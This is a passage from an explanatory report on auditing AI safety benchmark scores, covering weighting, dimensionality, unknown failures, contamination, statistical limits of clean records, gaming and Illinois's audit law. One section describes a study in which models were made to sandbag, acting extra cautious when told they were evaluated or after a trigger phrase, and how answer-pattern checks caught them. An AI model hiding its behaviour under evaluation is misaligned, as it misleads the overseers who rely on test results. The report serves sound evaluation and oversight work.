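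A score fails the audit if its claim covers a serious hazard that it doesn't measure. The publisher can add a measure or narrow the claim, for example to "this chatbot refuses single harmful requests from unskilled users more often than that one". The narrower claim is less impressive but could well be true. A score that passes may still miss hazards that neither the designers nor the auditor thought of. The result also depends on how strictly the auditor marks, so it makes sense to have two people mark the list independently.

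### Changing the weights

The third test measures how much a ranking depends on the compiler's choice of weights. In the earlier example, chatbot A leads chatbot B under the weighted mean as long as weapons, A's weak point, have less than 28.2 percent of the weight.

Suppose the auditor draws sets of four weights at random, with every set that adds up to 1 equally likely. This is like breaking a stick at three random points and using the four pieces as weights. The first piece is longer than 0.282 only if all three breaks fall beyond that point, which has a probability of (1 − 0.282)³. The share of random weightings under which A leads is therefore

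1 − (1 − 0.282)³ ≈ 0.63

A leads in 63 percent of weightings and B in 37 percent, so the ranking falls far short of the 95 percent pass mark. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much weapons matter, which the publisher has to defend openly, though the result doesn't show that the publisher chose bad weights. If A had passed 85 percent of the weapons prompts instead of 60, it would have led in 99 percent of weightings, and few readers would have had reason to dispute the weights.

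A ranking can pass this test and still be wrong, because the right weights may be unusual. When a weapons failure did 100 times as much harm as any other, the right weight for weapons was 97 percent. Only about one in 40,000 random weightings gives weapons that much. The auditor should therefore also try weights based on careful estimates of severity and exposure, and repeat the test with other rules for combining the scores, such as taking the minimum.

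### One dimension or several

The fourth test matters most when a publisher claims that its score measures a single trait, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The auditor needs a table showing which systems passed which items to compare how well statistical models with one dimension and with several predict results withheld from the fitting.

HarmBench would fail such an audit because three dimensions outperform the best single one by 0.064, well above the pass mark of 0.01. Even without the copyright items, two dimensions outperform one by 0.015.

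The auditor has to fit the best one-dimensional model they can before comparing it with a model that has more dimensions. The first one-dimensional model that Stewart and colleagues fitted had a log-loss of 0.470. A more flexible version, in which even a tested model with very low ability may have some chance of passing an item, reduced this to 0.322. Using only the first version in the comparison would have made the advantage of three dimensions look more than three times as large as it was.

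Stewart and colleagues also ran a simpler check that doesn't require a model of ability. They simulated random tables of the same size, with the same pass rate for each item, to see how much apparent structure chance alone would create. Several patterns in the real data stood out from the random ones, but only the largest should have if HarmBench measured one thing.

A score that fails this test mixes at least two tendencies, so two systems with equal scores may behave quite differently, though the score may still be useful as an index. If the score passes, its single dimension could still be reading ability or a habit of refusing everything. An auditor should therefore also work out what score a system would get by giving the same answer every time, and check how closely the score follows general capability.

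Components whose scores move in opposite directions are a problem even for an index. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined seven ways of combining safety benchmarks and tried to reproduce each combined ranking from 25 well-chosen items. They reproduced the rankings better when the components agreed more in direction, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between agreement and accuracy. For the average of all eight benchmarks, a ranking based on 25 random items had an accuracy of 0.65, which rose to 0.82 when they reversed only the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests.

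An auditor who finds opposed components knows that a steady score can hide large changes, and she should usually recommend separate scores.

### Sampling what the score leaves out

The fifth test addresses the central question most directly, because it measures some of the hazards the score leaves out. Suppose the second test listed 60 such hazards. The auditor picks ten at random, writes test items for them, and runs these on every system that has a score. She then checks whether systems with better scores also do better on the ten. The comparison of English hospitals' star ratings with deaths in critical care was a test of this kind, although the researchers chose critical care deliberately rather than at random.

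The number of systems matters as much as the number of hazards. If the score and the omitted hazards correlate at 0.7 across 18 systems, the 95 percent range for the true correlation extends down to about 0.35, below the pass mark of 0.5. The auditor would need 41 systems for the same correlation to pass. With 15 systems, the correlation would have to be about 0.81 to pass.

If the score doesn't predict results on the sampled hazards, readers have no good reason to extend it to hazards outside the test. A small study may have missed a link, but the burden of proof is on the publisher, who claims the link exists. If the score does predict those results, that is evidence that the hazards it measures represent the others, at least those on the list and for systems like those tested. Developers could weaken the link if they knew which ten hazards the auditor had picked, so she should draw the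 sample after they submit their systems and draw a new one for the next audit.

#### Failures nobody has listed

Nobody can draw a random sample from a list of unknown hazards. A tester can, however, draw a random sample of real use and watch for new kinds of failure. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate what such a sample has missed in 1953, and it now bears his name and Alan Turing's:

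chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of sessions

If 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 2,000 sessions with a coding agent, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 percent. The estimate uses failures seen only once because a tester who keeps finding new kinds of failure has probably not found them all.

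A developer eager to release will check this estimate repeatedly and may stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an upper limit that stays valid whenever the tester stops. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checking.

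The method puts an upper bound on how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not on how much harm they will do. A developer could correctly conclude that fewer than one session in 1,000 will produce a new kind of failure, and one of those failures could still delete a hospital database. The result also depends on someone recognising each failure and deciding whether it is new. Li and colleagues extend the method to testers whose tasks differ from real use in a known way, but an attack invented after release may not resemble anything in the sample.

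### Old items and new ones

For the sixth test, the auditor compares results on public items with results on new ones that the developer has never seen. Suppose a chatbot passes 980 of 1,000 public items and 930 of 1,000 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, its pass rate would be about 0.955 on both, and the usual test statistic is

z = (0.980 − 0.930) ÷ √(0.955 × 0.045 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 5.4

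A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance less than once in ten million comparisons. With only 100 items in each set, the same pass rates would give a z-score of about 1.7, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

As with AIR-Bench, a real gap could come from memorised items or from harder new ones. To tell which, the auditor can run both sets on a control model released before the public items. If the control falls from 90 to 88 percent, difficulty probably explains about 2 points of the chatbot's 5-point gap. The other 3 points would exceed the pass mark, but with 1,000 items in each set, the margin of error on that figure is also about 3 points. The auditor would need more items or several control models before she could blame the developer.

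*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen for harmful content, and reported a 57.2 percent drop in performance on novel prompts. Such a large drop suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because novel prompts can also be harder.

A small gap doesn't show that the developer has been honest. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks by rewording them, explains that a model may benefit from training on many problems with the same structure and still be unaffected by rewording. It therefore treats its findings of no difference as evidence about wording only. New items of an unfamiliar kind are a stricter test, but if a model scores lower on them, it is harder to tell whether the model had trained on the familiar kind or the new items are more difficult.

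### How much a clean record proves

Auditors often want to know what follows when a system doesn't fail at all. Suppose it fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
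|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57%, or 1 in 174 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 334 |
| 12,000 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Failure rates above the limit are implausible given the test record, but the true rate could be lower, even zero. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The first row is for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on AdvBench, meaning no failures, should change someone's mind. Suppose a dangerous chatbot fails 1 percent of the time and an acceptable one fails half as often. A clean result then cuts the odds that the chatbot is the dangerous one by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it cuts the odds by less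 than a quarter. A chatbot that fails 0.1 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts.

Kaur argues from this that safety benchmarks are still useful. They can give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, and a publisher can calculate in advance how strong its benchmark's evidence will be. Similarly, early drug approvals relied on the absence of bad reactions in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide, regulators began to require trials large enough to support that claim.

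#### Better attacks instead of more prompts

A tester who can't run 300,000 trials may be able to run more informative ones. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

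An attack tells testers more about whether a model is dangerous when its success rates on dangerous and acceptable models differ more. If a team breaks 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, its results provide no evidence about which kind a given model is. A high attack success rate, which testers often advertise, therefore doesn't show that a test is informative. These percentages are illustrations, and measuring them for a real team would require a supply of models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

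#### Three assumptions behind the limit

The formula treats trials as independent. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts may consist of 50 basic requests, each in 20 versions. If a chatbot always handles all versions of a request the same way, the test has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 5.8 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

The formula also assumes that the judge notices every failure. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, one model complied with 0.11 percent of harmful requests according to one AI judge and 1.12 percent according to another. When Gautam and colleagues compared judges of different sizes, the smallest gave a low rating or a pass to 44 percent of the conversations that the strongest had rated as severe failures. If a judge does miss 44 percent of failures, 1,000 trials with no recorded failures put the limit at about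 0.53 percent. Running more trials with the same judge would not correct this, so an auditor should have people check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

Finally, the limit applies to each trial, however the auditor defines one. If an agent's steps are independent and 1,000 of them go well, its failure rate per step could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, a task with 100 steps has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. Real steps depend on one another, so the auditor should test whole tasks where she can. For risks that build up over a sequence of attempts, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that a clean record limits the overall risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do.

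### Incidents and independent reports

Tests can't establish very low failure rates, so the seventh test compares the score with what happens in use. The surveys of English emergency patients provided this kind of check on the official waiting times. For a chatbot, the auditor could use incident reports, complaints, court cases, and a random sample of conversations that users have agreed to share.

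An auditor has to measure incidents relative to use, because a chatbot with 100 times as many users will probably have more incidents even if it is much safer. Serious incidents are also rare enough that luck matters a lot. If two equally used chatbots have four and nine serious incidents in a year, the difference could easily be due to chance, because two equally safe ones would show a gap at least that wide about 27 percent of the time.

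A company that looks hard for problems will find more of them than a company that doesn't, just as St George's drew attention to its own transplant results. Counting only companies' own reports would penalize the honest ones, so the auditor needs at least one source that the company doesn't control.

If systems with better scores have more incidents for the same use, the score may be missing what hurts people. Those systems may also attract riskier users, or their developers may report more incidents. If they have fewer incidents, the publisher has the most direct evidence it can get about common harms, but it learns little about disasters that haven't happened yet. BP's falling injury rates, for example, were accurate records of accidents but didn't measure the risk of a disaster.

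### Signs of gaming in the figures

These seven tests assume that no one has gamed the results. An auditor should also look for signs of gaming, the simplest of which is results bunched just on the passing side of a threshold. Inspectors used this sign to discover that a third of English ambulance trusts had altered response times around the eight-minute mark.

An auditor could apply the same idea to AI grades. Suppose 20 systems land within ten violating responses of the boundary for "Very Good". If only their quality decides where they land, about half should be on each side. Sixteen or more would land on the better side by chance only about 0.6 percent of the time. But MLCommons' published list of AILuminate grades covered only 15 systems, so this test needs more data.

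Bunching also has innocent explanations. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found a peak in emergency department waits at the four-hour target, though a much weaker one than for ambulances. A nurse who works faster as the limit approaches would produce such a peak without falsifying anything. Similarly, a developer may improve a model until it earns the grade and then stop. If a figure has no bunching, the auditor can rule out only small adjustments near the threshold, since someone who makes up results can choose ones well clear of it.

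#### Three checks on a model's answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose three checks for AI models, each of which needs more information than the one before.

The auditor can first look for improbable patterns of answers. Item response theory predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score looks normal. This test requires only the model's answers and the difficulty and discrimination of each item.

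The second check uses a 40-item test to compare the model's estimated ability with its past ability. This catches a model that changes its behaviour on every item, even if its pattern of answers looks ordinary. The third check, a response fingerprint, compares the answers with stored answers from the model the company says it is offering. It can reveal that a company has replaced one model with another of equal ability.

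To test the first two, the researchers made ordinary models sandbag (hide their usual behaviour in a test) by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for the type of harm on which they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Caught by the pattern of answers |
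|---|---|
| On every item | 35% |
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |

The comparison with past ability caught 84 percent of the models that were cautious throughout. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97 percent of runs in each of the three groups.

In a separate trial, the researchers collected new answers from 16 models on 500 items each and tried to identify the models from their fingerprints. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two other entries in the catalogue were so similar that they were probably the same model under two names. The fingerprints also showed that one service's results had changed over two months on 33.6 percent of the items in a truthfulness test, when ordinary variation would have accounted for about 2 percent, so its old safety score was based on different behaviour.

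These results are promising, but an auditor should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, which Bevan and Hood call a "tin opener", and not as proof. The researchers set the first check to flag 10 percent of honest models. If five of 100 models are sandbagging selectively, the check will catch four or five of them and also flag nine or ten honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. A jump in ability may only mean that the developer has made the model stricter.

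Passing the checks is even weaker evidence. Each group had only about 30 runs, and all the sandbagging came from written instructions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test the checks on models trained to evade them, and such a model could learn to fail a plausible selection of items.

### The audit hole

These checks depend on someone wanting to know the answer. Bevan and Hood observed that English health care had many inspectors and auditors, but nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings, much of which came from the organisations being rated. They called this the "audit hole". Evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance, during inquiries into other matters.

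Bevan and Hood also suggested a reason for the gap. A government that has promised shorter waits benefits from good figures whether or not they are true. They compared this to Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to retreat. They did not prove that ministers deliberately looked away, but the incentive to do so was clear enough. The publisher of an AI safety score may have a similar incentive if it needs developers to take part, and so may a government that wants its AI industry to look safe.

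One remedy is random inspection. Of the nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three had been doing so for about three years or more. If inspectors had visited a random tenth of all trusts each year, each of those three would have had a 27 percent chance of a visit over three years. The inspections would probably still have missed most of them, but a manager who knows he could lose his job after a visit may not want to risk adjusting the list.

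Visits can also reveal information that is missing from the figures. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in America and Australia, where inspectors received a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit. They thought a visit might have exposed the deaths at the Bristol heart unit, because staff there were distressed by what was happening. An auditor of an AI company would also benefit from interviewing the people who run the safety tests.

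People should know the rules by which others judge them, and random inspection can allow this. Bevan and Hood proposed making the process public but not its details in real time. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on. Similarly, a lottery can publish exactly how it draws the numbers without helping anyone predict them.

A safety benchmark could follow the same principle. Its publisher would announce the hazards, the marking rules and how it draws test items. It would keep the chosen items secret during the test and publish them after retiring them, which would let outsiders check them for mistakes. AILuminate already keeps its official prompts hidden. Developers could still train for the announced hazards, so the auditor would need to include some hazards outside the list.

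Bevan and Hood expected these measures to reduce gaming but not to end it. When they wrote, the NHS was instead moving from visits towards self-assessment and the analysis of existing data.

### Who could audit an AI safety score

Some of these tests need only public data. Stewart and colleagues could audit HELM Safety because its publisher releases the result of every item for every model. When a publisher releases only a grade, an outsider can't vary the weights, look for dimensions, or search for improbable patterns. A publisher that keeps its prompts secret can still make these tests possible by numbering the items and releasing the table of passes and failures without their text.

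Other tests need the developer to cooperate, for example by sharing incident records and samples of real use. Brundage and colleagues argue that such audits should give independent experts secure access to confidential information and let them set their own criteria instead of using the company's. They also want findings to lapse when changes to the system undermine them, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days.

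They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because it gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now auditors have to take some things on trust, even in a good audit.

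Independence is a problem because developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. They also propose a body to audit the auditors.

#### What Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require an annual audit of any developer that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains models using more than a set amount of computing power.

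The law addresses several of the problems above. The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a different one after a critical report.

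In the required audit, the auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks, which are a company's written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The audit does not test safety scores. The company must have a framework, publish it and follow it, but it sets its own thresholds for danger, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a lax framework. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to a series of separate suicides.

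An audit may also involve scores indirectly, because the same section forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company cited a good benchmark score as proof that its model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, an auditor would arguably have to consider whether the score supported that claim. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had sincerely misread its score might be exempt.

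Industry critics doubt that auditors can do even the required work consistently. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes a representative of TechNet, an industry group, who objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's objection has some force, but it is a better argument for writing standards than for forgoing audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

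Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

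The Illinois law will also produce information that would help with the seventh test, but outsiders won't be able to use it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours. Those reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the state's annual summary, due from 2029, will give only anonymised and combined figures. Researchers won't be able to use the summary to check whether models with better safety scores have fewer serious incidents, because it won't show which model was involved in each incident.
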